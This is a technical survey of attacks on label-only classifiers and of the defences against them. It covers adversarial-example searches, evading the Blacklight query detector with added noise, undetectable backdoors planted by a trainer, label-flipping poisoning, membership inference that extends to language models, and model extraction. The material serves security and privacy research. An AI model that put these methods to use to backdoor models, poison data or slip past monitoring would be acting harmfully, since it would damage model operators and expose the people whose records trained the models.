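When the attack could aim for any wrong label, HopSkipJump changed each number in the image by about half a brightness step on average after 20,000 queries. Reaching a chosen label is much harder when there are a thousand labels. *GuidedRay* tested how often a single pattern of ups and downs reaches the chosen label at any strength. On ImageNet, patterns derived from a picture with a different label worked 0.5% of the time, and patterns derived from a picture that already had the chosen label worked 10% of the time. On a dataset with only ten labels, the figures were 21% and 39%. This difficulty doesn't arise with a two-label filter, which has only one wrong label.

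The most efficient attacks now need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which builds on RayS and ADBA but starts from a better pattern. Classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the kinds of detail, from broad shading to fine texture, that vary most within ordinary pictures. DPAttack therefore builds its starting pattern from the picture's own statistics, without any queries. The median change needed to fool ResNet-50 with this pattern is 0.07 per number, compared with 0.34 for ADBA's starting pattern.

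They tested the attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and a limit of 0.05. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which each attack succeeded.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump (2019) | RayS (2020) | ADBA (2025) | DPAttack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 17 | 23 | 55 |
| 100 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 66 |
| 500 | 21 | 71 | 88 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

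The table's success rates for HopSkipJump are probably too low. In Chen and colleagues' own tests on a ResNet-50, half of the photographs needed a change of at most 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well within the limit of 0.05. Yet Liu and colleagues report success on only 21%, and Wang and colleagues on 13% with up to 10,000 queries. Different settings or photographs may explain the gap. Either way, the table is better evidence of how well the newest attacks work than of how much they improve on HopSkipJump.

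Liu and colleagues also used DPAttack on the commercial image-labelling services of Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. Under the same limit, it fooled them on 75% to 100% of the test photographs, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. About twenty labels give very little information about a classifier's boundary in 150,528 dimensions. The attacker relies mostly on general knowledge of how image classifiers fail, which the service can't hide.

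### Attacks that need no answers

An attacker with a good substitute model may not need any outputs from the target, because attacks on one model often work on another. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), this can hold even for neural networks with very different structures, if their training data is similar. These transfer attacks use the substitute's gradients and scores, so limiting the target's output to a label doesn't make them harder.

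Transfer attacks are less reliable than attacks that query the target. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for examples made against several substitutes at once, but Ma and colleagues call the success of transfer attacks inconsistent. The attacker also needs a suitable substitute, and perhaps data similar to the target's training data. An attacker without a suitable substitute can train one on labels collected from the target, but collecting them requires queries.

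A transferred example can still be a good starting point for a label-only search. Ma and colleagues tried this on the vision transformer with ResNet-50 as the substitute. After 1,000 queries the mean distance was 29 when they started from a transferred example and 43 when they started from a random direction. By 10,000 queries the difference had almost disappeared.

Operators can train a model on adversarial examples made with several substitute models. Brendel and colleagues report that this defence withstood almost all the attacks in a 2017 contest. It is less suited to stopping an attacker who queries the model itself, because they can search for inputs that this particular model misclassifies.

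### Moving the boundary

A defence that works against all of these attackers has to move the boundary away from the images it protects. In adversarial training, the operator repeatedly generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. Chen and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained this way, allowing changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value. HopSkipJump succeeded on 11% of the images with 50,000 queries, while a standard attack that used the model's gradients succeeded on 7.4%. The attacker who saw only labels did at least as well as the one who had the whole model, so the protection came from the training.

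Photographs are harder to protect than digits. With 1,000 queries per image, Liu and colleagues fooled adversarially trained models on about a fifth of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, and about half of those in ImageNet. The ImageNet rate is well below the 98% for the ordinary ResNet-50, though the adversarially trained model also had a different architecture.

These success rates show only what known attacks can do. Certified robustness instead gives a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. One method, randomized smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

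Suppose there are two labels, the noise added to each pixel value has standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies get the majority label. Moving the image reduces this share fastest if the boundary between the labels is flat and the image moves straight towards it. In that worst case, the boundary is zσ away, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The majority label therefore can't change until the image has moved at least zσ.

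With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z is 2.33, so no change smaller than 1.16 can alter the label. This certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the whole model and sends unlimited queries. But the attacks in the second table may change every number in a 224-by-224 image by 0.05, which adds up to a distance of 19, so the certificate covers only a small part of what they are allowed to do. The operator also has to classify many noisy copies for each query. These copies only give an estimate of p, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

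Random noise without such a proof is a weaker defence. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier method that also takes a majority vote over points around the image. HopSkipJump succeeded against it on 82% of the digit images after 2,000 queries, with the same limit of 0.3.

### Watching for similar queries

Label-only attacks send many nearly identical images, so the operator can also stop them by detecting the similarity. Blacklight, a detection system, computes a set of short fingerprints for each incoming image and raises an alarm if too many match those of recent queries. If the alarm comes within the first few dozen queries, the operator can block the attacker from sending the rest.

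Liu and colleagues ran the attacks against Blacklight with up to 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after an average of 2 to 9 queries, and none of them succeeded on any image. It detected the original form of DPAttack on more than three quarters of the images. The researchers then added random noise to each query so that the fingerprints no longer matched. After that, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and DPAttack succeeded on about 42% of the images.

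The attack's own designers ran this test, against one detector with fixed settings. An operator could use fingerprints that are less sensitive to noise, but these might also flag customers who legitimately send similar pictures, such as consecutive video frames. If the attacker spread the queries over several accounts, the operator would have to compare queries across customers. The detector has nothing to compare in a transfer attack, because the attacker does all the searching on another model and may send only one image.

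## A classifier with a backdoor planted by its trainer

Whoever trains a classifier can build in inputs that it gets wrong, while an outsider has to search for them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "decline". The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells customers advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves their loans.

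### A secret pattern in the application

The simplest backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe treats the application as a string of bits. The trainer divides the bits into groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The backdoor opens if every group with a secret bit of 1 contains an odd number of 1s and every other group contains an even number.

Suppose there are four groups of three bits and the secret is 1101. The application 101 001 110 000 has the wrong count in the first and last groups. Changing one bit in each gives 100 001 110 001, which activates the backdoor. The classifier then ignores its usual calculation and gives whichever answer another bit of the application specifies.

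With 40 groups, ordinary applications almost never fit the pattern, and looking for it with queries is like guessing a 40-bit password one try at a time. But anyone who finds the secret in the weights, or works it out from enough altered applications, can use the backdoor too.

### Replacing the pattern with a signature

A digital signature solves both problems for the trainer. The trainer generates two keys. The secret signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that fits only that message. The verification key lets anyone check the signature but doesn't help them produce one.

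1. The trainer trains an honest classifier and adds a signature check that runs alongside it. Ordinary network layers can carry out the check, which contains only the verification key.
2. The check splits each application into an answer bit, a stretch of bits that might be a signature, and everything else.
3. If the signature is valid for the answer bit and everything else, the classifier returns the answer bit. Otherwise it returns the honest classifier's answer.
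4. To get a loan approved, the trainer sets the answer bit to "approve", signs the application and writes the signature into details that the bank won't notice.

The bank can't find this backdoor by sending queries. The two classifiers differ only on applications that contain a valid signature, so any method of finding a difference would also forge a signature. Secure signature schemes exist as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The bank still couldn't find the backdoor if the classifier returned detailed scores, because the scores would also be identical on every application the bank could come up with.

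The bank may discover the signature check by reading the classifier's weights, but it still can't produce an application that triggers the backdoor. Intercepting a customer's altered application doesn't let the bank make another, because the signature is valid only for that application.

The bank might also try to remove the backdoor by training the classifier further on its own data. Training adjusts weights that affect the classifier's answers to the training examples. The signature check doesn't affect those answers, so in most natural versions of the backdoor, further training leaves the check unchanged.

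### A backdoor that survives inspection of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction is for a bank that can read the whole model. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the inputs by random numbers g, adds the products and a random offset to get t, and computes cos(2πt). Training sets only the weights that combine these cosines. The classifier approves the loan if the weighted sum is positive.

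An honest trainer draws each unit's g from a normal distribution, but a dishonest one first picks a secret shift s, a list of small changes to a few of the inputs. The dishonest trainer then draws each g so that adding s to any application changes t by almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. The cosine repeats whenever t rises by 1, so a half-integer change reverses its sign. If t goes from 0.1 to 3.6, the cosine goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Adding s reverses the sign of every unit, so the sum also changes sign and the decision changes from "decline" to "approve".

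The trainer can hand over the weights, the training data and even the random numbers. The numbers look normally distributed except along the direction of s, where they bunch into evenly spaced bands. Finding that direction without knowing s is believed to be infeasible. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The proof for a similar backdoor in another type of one-layer network assumes that sparse PCA is hard. In this setting, sparse PCA is the problem of detecting slightly more variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

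In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice version with two standard Python libraries. The real shift reversed 87% of answers at their first setting and over 99% at a better one. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. Their models had at most 128 inputs, and they warn that the underlying problem may not be hard to solve at that size.

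This backdoor has two weaknesses. The shift is the same for every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key. The backdoor also gives the trainer little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that someone without the key can do better than the trainer. This fits Collins and colleagues' results, in which a random fake key also reversed about 49% of answers. An outsider who tried random shifts and watched the yes-or-no output would probably need only a few attempts to reverse an answer.

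Researchers have since extended such backdoors to deeper networks:

- Bogdanov and colleagues plant one that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect, and prove that outsiders can't match what it does. It requires a fixed random first layer, among other restrictions. It also doesn't flip labels, but makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter ordinary image classifiers that someone else has already trained. On a set of small photographs with ten labels, their trigger produced the chosen label at least 93% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They hide the change under random noise in the weights and prove, assuming sparse PCA is hard, that nobody can feasibly distinguish the result from a clean model with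 the same noise. The proof doesn't rule out noticing the noise itself.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could try to prevent tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. This would stop the random-feature backdoor. However, producing the proof takes much more work than the training, and the approach doesn't suit a bank that is also paying for the company's expertise.

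Randomized smoothing, which takes the majority vote of a classifier's answers on noisy copies of an input, is not a reliable defense against such a backdoor. A trainer who wants a particular application approved can make the classifier answer wrongly on every input near it, so the majority vote will also be wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly correct, even if the program is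 always wrong when given x and y directly.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the method relies on writing rules as sums, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. Suppose the bank should approve a loan only if the applicant has a steady job (a) and no past defaults (b). The rule is then −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab, which equals 1 if both conditions hold and −1 otherwise. Any yes-or-no rule about yes-or-no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The bank proceeds in three steps.

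1. It queries the purchased classifier using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the products that have large weights.
2. It discards the classifier and keeps only the list of products. If the classifier is accurate enough, a backdoor can't add a product to this list or remove one.
3. It estimates the weight of each product from its own labelled examples and builds a new classifier.

The new classifier almost certainly contains nothing the trainer could have influenced, but only under strict conditions. Every combination of inputs must be equally likely, which is not true of incomes and addresses. The true labels must also closely follow a rule with no small weights. If the smallest weight is τ, this rule and the purchased classifier must each disagree with the true labels on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. For the two-condition rule above, that is one application in 576. For a decision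 tree that asks up to four questions, the smallest weight can be 1/8, and the limit is then one in 9,216, which is more accurate than anyone can be in predicting loan repayment.

A less demanding method works for labels that are numbers, such as a credit score, if they nearly follow a linear formula. The bank picks two random points on a line through the application and extrapolates from the classifier's scores there to estimate the application's score. It repeats this and takes the median. The method needs no labelled examples, but it needs scores, so a bank that receives only "approve" or "decline" from the company's server can't use it.

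Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work in general. If the true labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect classifier is no more useful than collecting new labelled examples, and the bank might as well train its own. They leave open whether the method can cover a broader range of real data. This matters because further training on clean images, a common remedy, weakened the image backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues in some tests but not reliably.

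### An insider who can only change training labels

Some insiders have much less control than the trainer. A contractor who records which past loans were repaid can't change the training code or the weights, but can enter false labels. Researchers often call this "label flipping", which is easy to confuse with what a backdoor does. A backdoor changes the finished classifier's answer to a specially altered application. A false training label changes what the classifier learns in the first place, so it can affect ordinary applications that nobody has altered. (It can also make the classifier leak more about other people's records.)

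*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a test on a classifier that labels network traffic as an attack or harmless. The researchers relabelled some of the 1,134 attacks in the training data as harmless. With 5% or 10% relabelled, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. With 15% (170 attacks) relabelled, it missed 38.7% of them. The exact threshold may not apply to other classifiers, because this one was small and its accuracy varied widely between training runs even with correct labels.

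In other experiments, a similar share of false labels did far more or far less damage. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a vehicle classifier trained with 48 trucks relabelled as cars. These were 0.5% of all training labels but about a sixth of the trucks. The classifier labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), by contrast, relabelling drawings of circles as donuts had little effect until most of the circles had false labels.

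An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels of training images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines one such attack, FLIP. The attacker first trains models on images that contain a trigger, then works out which labels to change in the clean data so that training on it has the same effect.

A backdoor planted this way can't be as well hidden as one based on signatures. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors that enter training only through labels. If training on labelled examples teaches a classifier which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn this too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check is, the attacker can't install it through labels either. The proof assumes that the defender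 can read the weights and already has labelled examples of triggers, which a bank that has never knowingly seen an altered application would not have.

### Why a one-bit output doesn't help

In all these cases, the attacker wants the model to output one particular bit, such as "approve", so a one-bit output is enough. The trainer doesn't need to learn anything from the answers, and the contractor who supplied the false labels doesn't even need to send a query.

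Limiting the input would help more. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and it has to fit into details that the bank won't notice. A photograph of 150,528 numbers has room for this, since changing 512 of them by at most one brightness step is enough. A loan form may not have enough room, especially if the bank rounds the amount to the nearest thousand and takes addresses from a standard list. The trainer could use the 40-bit pattern instead, which needs only about 40 adjustable bits, but then anyone who found the secret in the weights could use the backdoor too.

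## A classifier trained on private records

Other attackers want to use the classifier's answers to learn about the people whose records it was trained on, whereas the loan customers only wanted approval.

In a membership inference attack, someone who has a particular record and can query a model tries to find out whether that record was in the model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients to predict how they will react to a drug. The model doesn't predict whether someone has cancer, but an attacker who has a neighbour's medical data and learns that it was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has cancer. Data owners can use the same technique to check whether a company trained a model on their data without permission.

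Because the hidden fact is a single yes or no, the 2^k bound offers no protection here.

### Guessing from a correct label

The simplest attack takes one query. The attacker sends the record, whose correct label they know, and guesses that it was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. This works because models usually label their training records more accurately than new ones.

Suppose half of the records the attacker tests are members. For a member, the guess is right whenever the label is correct, so the success rate is the model's training accuracy. For a non-member, the guess is right whenever the label is wrong, so the success rate is 1 minus the test accuracy. The average of the two is

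½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy).

If a model labels 100% of its training records and 80% of new records correctly, the attack is right 60% of the time. Researchers call this the gap attack because its success depends only on the gap between the two accuracies, and without a gap it does no better than random guessing.

### Distance in place of the score

Most early attacks relied on the model's confidence scores, which tend to be higher for training records. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker can get much the same information from labels alone, by measuring how much they can change a record before its label changes.

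Logistic regression, a simple classifier with a flat decision boundary, shows why. A record with score s lies at a distance from the boundary proportional to ln(s/(1 − s)), so a record with a score of 0.99 is about 2.1 times as far away as one with a score of 0.90. Ranking records by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by score. A neural network's boundary is curved, but it is often nearly flat close to any one record. The attack has four steps.

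1. The attacker trains a model on similar data, usually called a shadow model. The attacker knows which records went into it.
2. The attacker measures how far members and non-members lie from the shadow model's boundary and picks the threshold that best separates them.
3. The attacker measures the target record's distance from the real model's boundary, using a label-only search such as HopSkipJump. If the model already mislabels the record, the distance counts as zero.
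4. If the distance is above the threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

For records that aren't images, the attacker can add random noise or flip random entries and count how often the label stays the same. This gives a cruder measure of the same distance.

The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when half of the tested records were members. The label-only column gives results for the distance search on the two image datasets and for random noise on the others.

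| Dataset | Training records | Gap attack | Attack using scores | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 30,000 | 83.5 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 57.8 |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 10,000 | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 10,000 | 67.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Location (places visited) | 1,600 | 72.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
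| Adult (census records) | 10,000 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

The label-only attack stays within four points of the attack that uses scores, but it needs many more queries. The distance search takes about 2,500 queries per image, which would have cost about 25 cents at one commercial service's prices, and the noise attack used 10,000 per record.

These models overfit badly. The gap attack's 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 implies that the model was 67 points more accurate on its training data than on test data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets to match earlier experiments and found that every attack gets weaker as the training set grows.

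Like the label-only searches it builds on, the method works on a classifier with two labels. But such a classifier can't have a 67-point gap, because guessing gets half of the test records right. Adult is the only two-label dataset in the table, and the label-only attack did no better on it than the gap attack.

### Masking the scores

Several defences against membership inference change a model's confidence scores but not its labels, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call confidence masking. MemGuard, for example, adds carefully chosen noise to the scores without changing which label scores highest. On MNIST and the four non-image datasets, it reduced the score-based attack's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, but left the label-only attack's accuracy unchanged. The label-only attack also works against a service that returns only labels, which is the most extreme form of confidence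 masking.

Reducing overfitting is more promising, but one common method can help an attacker. Developers often train image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture as well as the original. With 2,500 training images from CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. The distance attack became less accurate. But an attacker who sent shifted copies of the target image did better than before, because the model had been fitted to those copies too. This attack was even more accurate than the score-based attack on the model trained without shifted copies.

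### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack that is right 60% of the time may be harmless or dangerous, depending on how its mistakes are distributed. Its true positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members.

Suppose an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were patients in a clinic's training data. Against the model with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the gap attack has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 80%. It flags all 100 patients and 7,920 other people, so only about 1 in 80 of those it flags was a patient. A second attack has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both attacks are right about 60% of the time when half of the tested records are members, but the second flags 20 patients and about 10 other people, so about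 two thirds of those it flags were patients.

Researchers therefore now fix a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the true positive rate. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi et al., 2024) tested the early label-only attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false positive rate, the distance attack identified 1.3% of members, hardly better than guessing, even though the researchers had full access to the model when measuring distances. The gap attack identified none, because it has no threshold that an attacker can raise to avoid false positives. LiRA, a strong attack that uses scores, identified 16.2%. By this measure, hiding the scores had helped a great deal against the attacks known in 2021.

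The distance attack does so badly because some records are easy to classify. A typical photograph of a ship may lie far from the boundary whether or not the model was trained on it, so many non-members are above the threshold however high the attacker sets it. LiRA avoids this problem by comparing the record's score with its scores on shadow models trained with and without that record. It typically uses 128 shadow models, which takes a lot of computation. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites a test in which LiRA did little better than random guessing with only two shadow models.

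Label-only attacks can do well at low false positive rates when records are unusual. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) attacked a model protected by HAMP, a defence that includes confidence masking. They sent the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each target image and recorded which copies it gave the image's assigned label. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this identified 28.5% of the members. The targets had deliberately wrong labels, which a model is unlikely to predict unless it was trained on them, so the result shows the risk for unusual records, not typical ones.

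### From thousands of queries to one

Chaudhari and colleagues' own attack, Chameleon, combines 64 queries with false training labels like those the contractor could enter. Before training, the attacker adds copies of the target record with a wrong label. If the real record isn't in the training data, the model learns the wrong label. If it is, its correct label counteracts the false ones, and the model is more likely to label the record correctly.

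If the attacker adds too many mislabeled copies, the model gets the record wrong whether or not it was trained on the real one, and the attacker learns nothing from its label. Adding a fixed eight copies raised LiRA's true positive rate from 16.2% to 91.4% but reduced the label-only distance attack's rate to zero. Chameleon therefore adds copies one at a time. At each step it trains shadow models without the real record, and it stops when their average score for the correct label falls below 0.15. This took an average of 1.4 copies per record on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Once the real model has been trained, the attacker queries it with the record and 64 close variants and counts the wrong labels. At a 1% false positive rate, Chameleon identified 22.8% of members on CIFAR-10 and 52.5% on CIFAR-100. The false labels lowered the model's test accuracy by less than two points.

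Two other attacks from 2024 need a single query and no access to the training data. *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, YOQO, in which the attacker looks for an input whose label would change if the record were added to the training data. Training on a record tends to push the nearby boundary away from it, which leaves a narrow strip of inputs that get the record's label only if the record was in the training data. To find such an input, the attacker trains 16 pairs of shadow models, with and without the record, and adjusts an input until the two groups give it different labels. The attacker then sends this input to the real model, and the label it returns indicates whether the record was in the training data.

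On a model trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, YOQO was right 81.7% of the time. The distance attack was right 81.4% of the time, using more than 20,000 queries per record. On shopping histories, YOQO was right at most 70% of the time, compared with 74% for the distance attack. YOQO also returns only a yes or no for each record, so the attacker can't accept fewer correct identifications in exchange for fewer false ones.

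*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that trains several models without the target record, then alters the record just enough to fool them. If the real model gets the altered image wrong, it behaves like a model that wasn't trained on the record. If it still gives the correct label, the attacker guesses "member". A larger change produces fewer false accusations but also finds fewer members. The attack sets the size of the change separately for each record, so easy images get larger changes and cause fewer mistakes. When each attack named 4.4% of the CIFAR-10 records as members, 39% of the distance attack's accusations were false, compared with 10% of OSLO's.

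The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-100. All the figures are for the same type of network trained on half of the dataset's training images, but they come from two papers, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Queries per record | True positive rate at 1% false positives | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (2021) | about 2,500 | 3.6% | shadow models |
| Chameleon (2024) | about 64 | 52.5% | shadow models and false training labels |
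| OSLO (2024) | 1 | 18.9% | shadow models |

Neither a query limit nor a detector like Blacklight can stop an attack that needs only one query. The attacker does most of the work before contacting the service, and needs data much like the training data to do it. Peng and colleagues used 25,000 images. An attacker may find it easy to collect that many photographs but not that many records of patients with a rare disease.

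*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes two later attacks. One uses 10 to 50 queries per record. The other, LoMime, uses up to a million queries to copy the model and then tests any number of records on the copy. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends label-only attacks to classifiers whose inputs are graphs, which can represent molecules or social networks.

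### Labels that come with an explanation

A bank that declines a loan may also have to give a reason. Hamdache and colleagues note that US law requires this for adverse credit decisions, and that EU law requires explanations for some decisions made with high-risk AI systems. A common explanation is a counterfactual, a slightly changed application that would have received the other answer. The size of the change gives the attacker an estimate of the distance to the model's decision boundary, which would otherwise take thousands of queries to measure.

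In XposedMIA, the attacker first chooses a threshold by requesting explanations for a few dozen records whose membership they already know. Each target then takes one query. With the most revealing of three methods for generating counterfactuals, the attack was right 95% of the time on Purchase, 82% on Texas and 80% on Location. On Adult it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, because that model had no gap between training and test accuracy. These are average accuracies, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify while making few false accusations.

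### Language models that return only text

Researchers who study language models use "label-only" for attackers who see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it. That text can carry far more than one bit, because each token, a word or piece of a word, is one of tens of thousands of possibilities.

Attacks based on small changes to the input failed against Pythia-6.9B, an open large language model. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried three versions and measured the AUC, the chance that a random member of the training data gets a higher membership score than a random non-member. It was between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They attribute the failure partly to training, because large language models usually go through each text only once or a few times and so overfit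 much less than a small image classifier.

In the paper's own attack, PETAL, the attacker sends the beginning of a text, sees which token the model produces next and measures how similar it is in meaning to the real one. If the real next token is "love", getting "like" suggests that the model gave "love" a higher probability than if it had produced "hate". The attacker repeats this for every token and uses an open model to convert the similarities into estimated probabilities. If the text as a whole seems probable, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data.

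PETAL had an AUC of 0.64 on Pythia-6.9B, the same as an attack that used the true probabilities. At a 1% false positive rate, PETAL identified 4.9% of members, while the other attack identified 6.2%. The members and non-members in this test came from different periods, which may have made them easier to tell apart. In a second test without this problem, the AUC ranged from 0.54 for web pages to 0.87 for computer code.

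Newer attacks also use only text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports results that rival those of attacks using the model's internal values. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether a model was trained on material about a particular entity, rather than on one exact text. All these attacks depend on the wording of the output, so they wouldn't work on a model that could only answer yes or no.

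### A limit that doesn't depend on the output

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn by changing training so that adding or removing any one record has little effect on the resulting model. In the standard definition, given by Modi and colleagues, a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set of outcomes, the probability of those outcomes with one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers set δ to a tiny number, such as 0.00001.

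A limit on membership inference follows directly.

- Take any record and any attack, with any number of queries. Let the outcome be that the attack ends with the guess "member".
- If the record was in the training data, the probability of this outcome is the true positive rate. If not, it is the false positive rate.
- The attacker learns about the training data only through the model, so the definition applies to this outcome. The true positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ.

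At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, an attack can identify at most 2.7% of members. Among the 10,000 people in the clinic example, at most about 1 in 37 of the attacker's accusations could be expected to be right. The limit holds even if the attacker sees every score or the weights, and it holds for any choice of the other training records, so adding false labels doesn't raise it. However, it applies to one record at a time. If a patient has three records in the data, the factor is e^(3ε), and the limit rises from 2.7% to 20%.

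The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can contribute to a weight update and then adds random noise to the update. This makes the model less accurate. The table shows Modi and colleagues' results for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, next to the limit on attacks.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 52.5% |
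| 4 | 54.6% | 61.8% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 70.1% |

The best published results are higher, at about 60% accuracy for ε = 1 and over 80% for ε = 8, but the best models without differential privacy exceed 99%. Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less on easier tasks. On handwritten digits, Modi and colleagues reached 97.4% at ε = 2.

Known attacks often fall far short of the limit. Chaudhari and colleagues found that Chameleon's true positive rate fell from 22.6% to 6.1% at ε = 100, where the formula guarantees nothing. At ε = 4 it fell to zero, though the model's accuracy also dropped from 84.3% to 49.4%. An operator who chooses a large ε because known attacks are weak may still be taking a risk. Modi and colleagues cite tests in which researchers planted specially designed records in the training data and, in some cases, measured leaks within 30% of the proven ε.

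Modi and colleagues also propose filtering out the most unusual records during training. In one test on handwritten digits, this reduced the measured leak from an ε of about 3 to zero and lowered test accuracy by less than one point. The proven limit stays the same, though, so a better attack might still find a leak.

An operator can also limit the loss of accuracy by starting from a model trained on public data and using the private records only for the final stage of training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that combining this method with differential privacy gave the best balance of the defences they compared, preventing most of the leak with only a small loss of accuracy.

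## A neural network reconstructed from its labels

The membership inference attack LoMime copies a classifier only to test records on the copy. Other attackers want the copy itself. A competitor could sell the copy's answers without paying for the training, which can cost millions of dollars.

### Matching the labels and recovering the weights

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original can train a substitute on the original's labels. They don't need to know how the original works inside, and the substitute's weights will usually look nothing like the original's.

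The usual measure of success is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models return the same label. It can be misleading. If a spam filter blocks 1% of ordinary mail, a substitute that allows everything agrees with it on 99% of that mail but is no use to a spammer.

High agreement also doesn't show that an attacker has found the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partly recovered weights with training on labels. When they made the weight recovery harder, it got more signs wrong, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals. On two small artificial networks, agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%. On two CIFAR-10 photo classifiers it was only 56% and 58%, though still higher than for a model made by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The weight recovery also had help that a real attacker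 would lack, such as the original's gradients.

An attacker who recovers the weights gets a copy that matches the original on unusual inputs as well as typical ones. But some properties of a network have no effect on its labels, so no number of queries can reveal them:

- The order of the neurons within a layer. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes nothing.
- The scale of a single neuron. Doubling all the numbers that go into it and halving the weights on its output cancels out.
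- The overall scale of the scores. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 50%, and gives some input a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the raw score behind that probability squares the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Doubling every raw score changes all the probabilities in this way but none of the labels.
- With three or more labels, any amount added equally to the raw scores of all of them.

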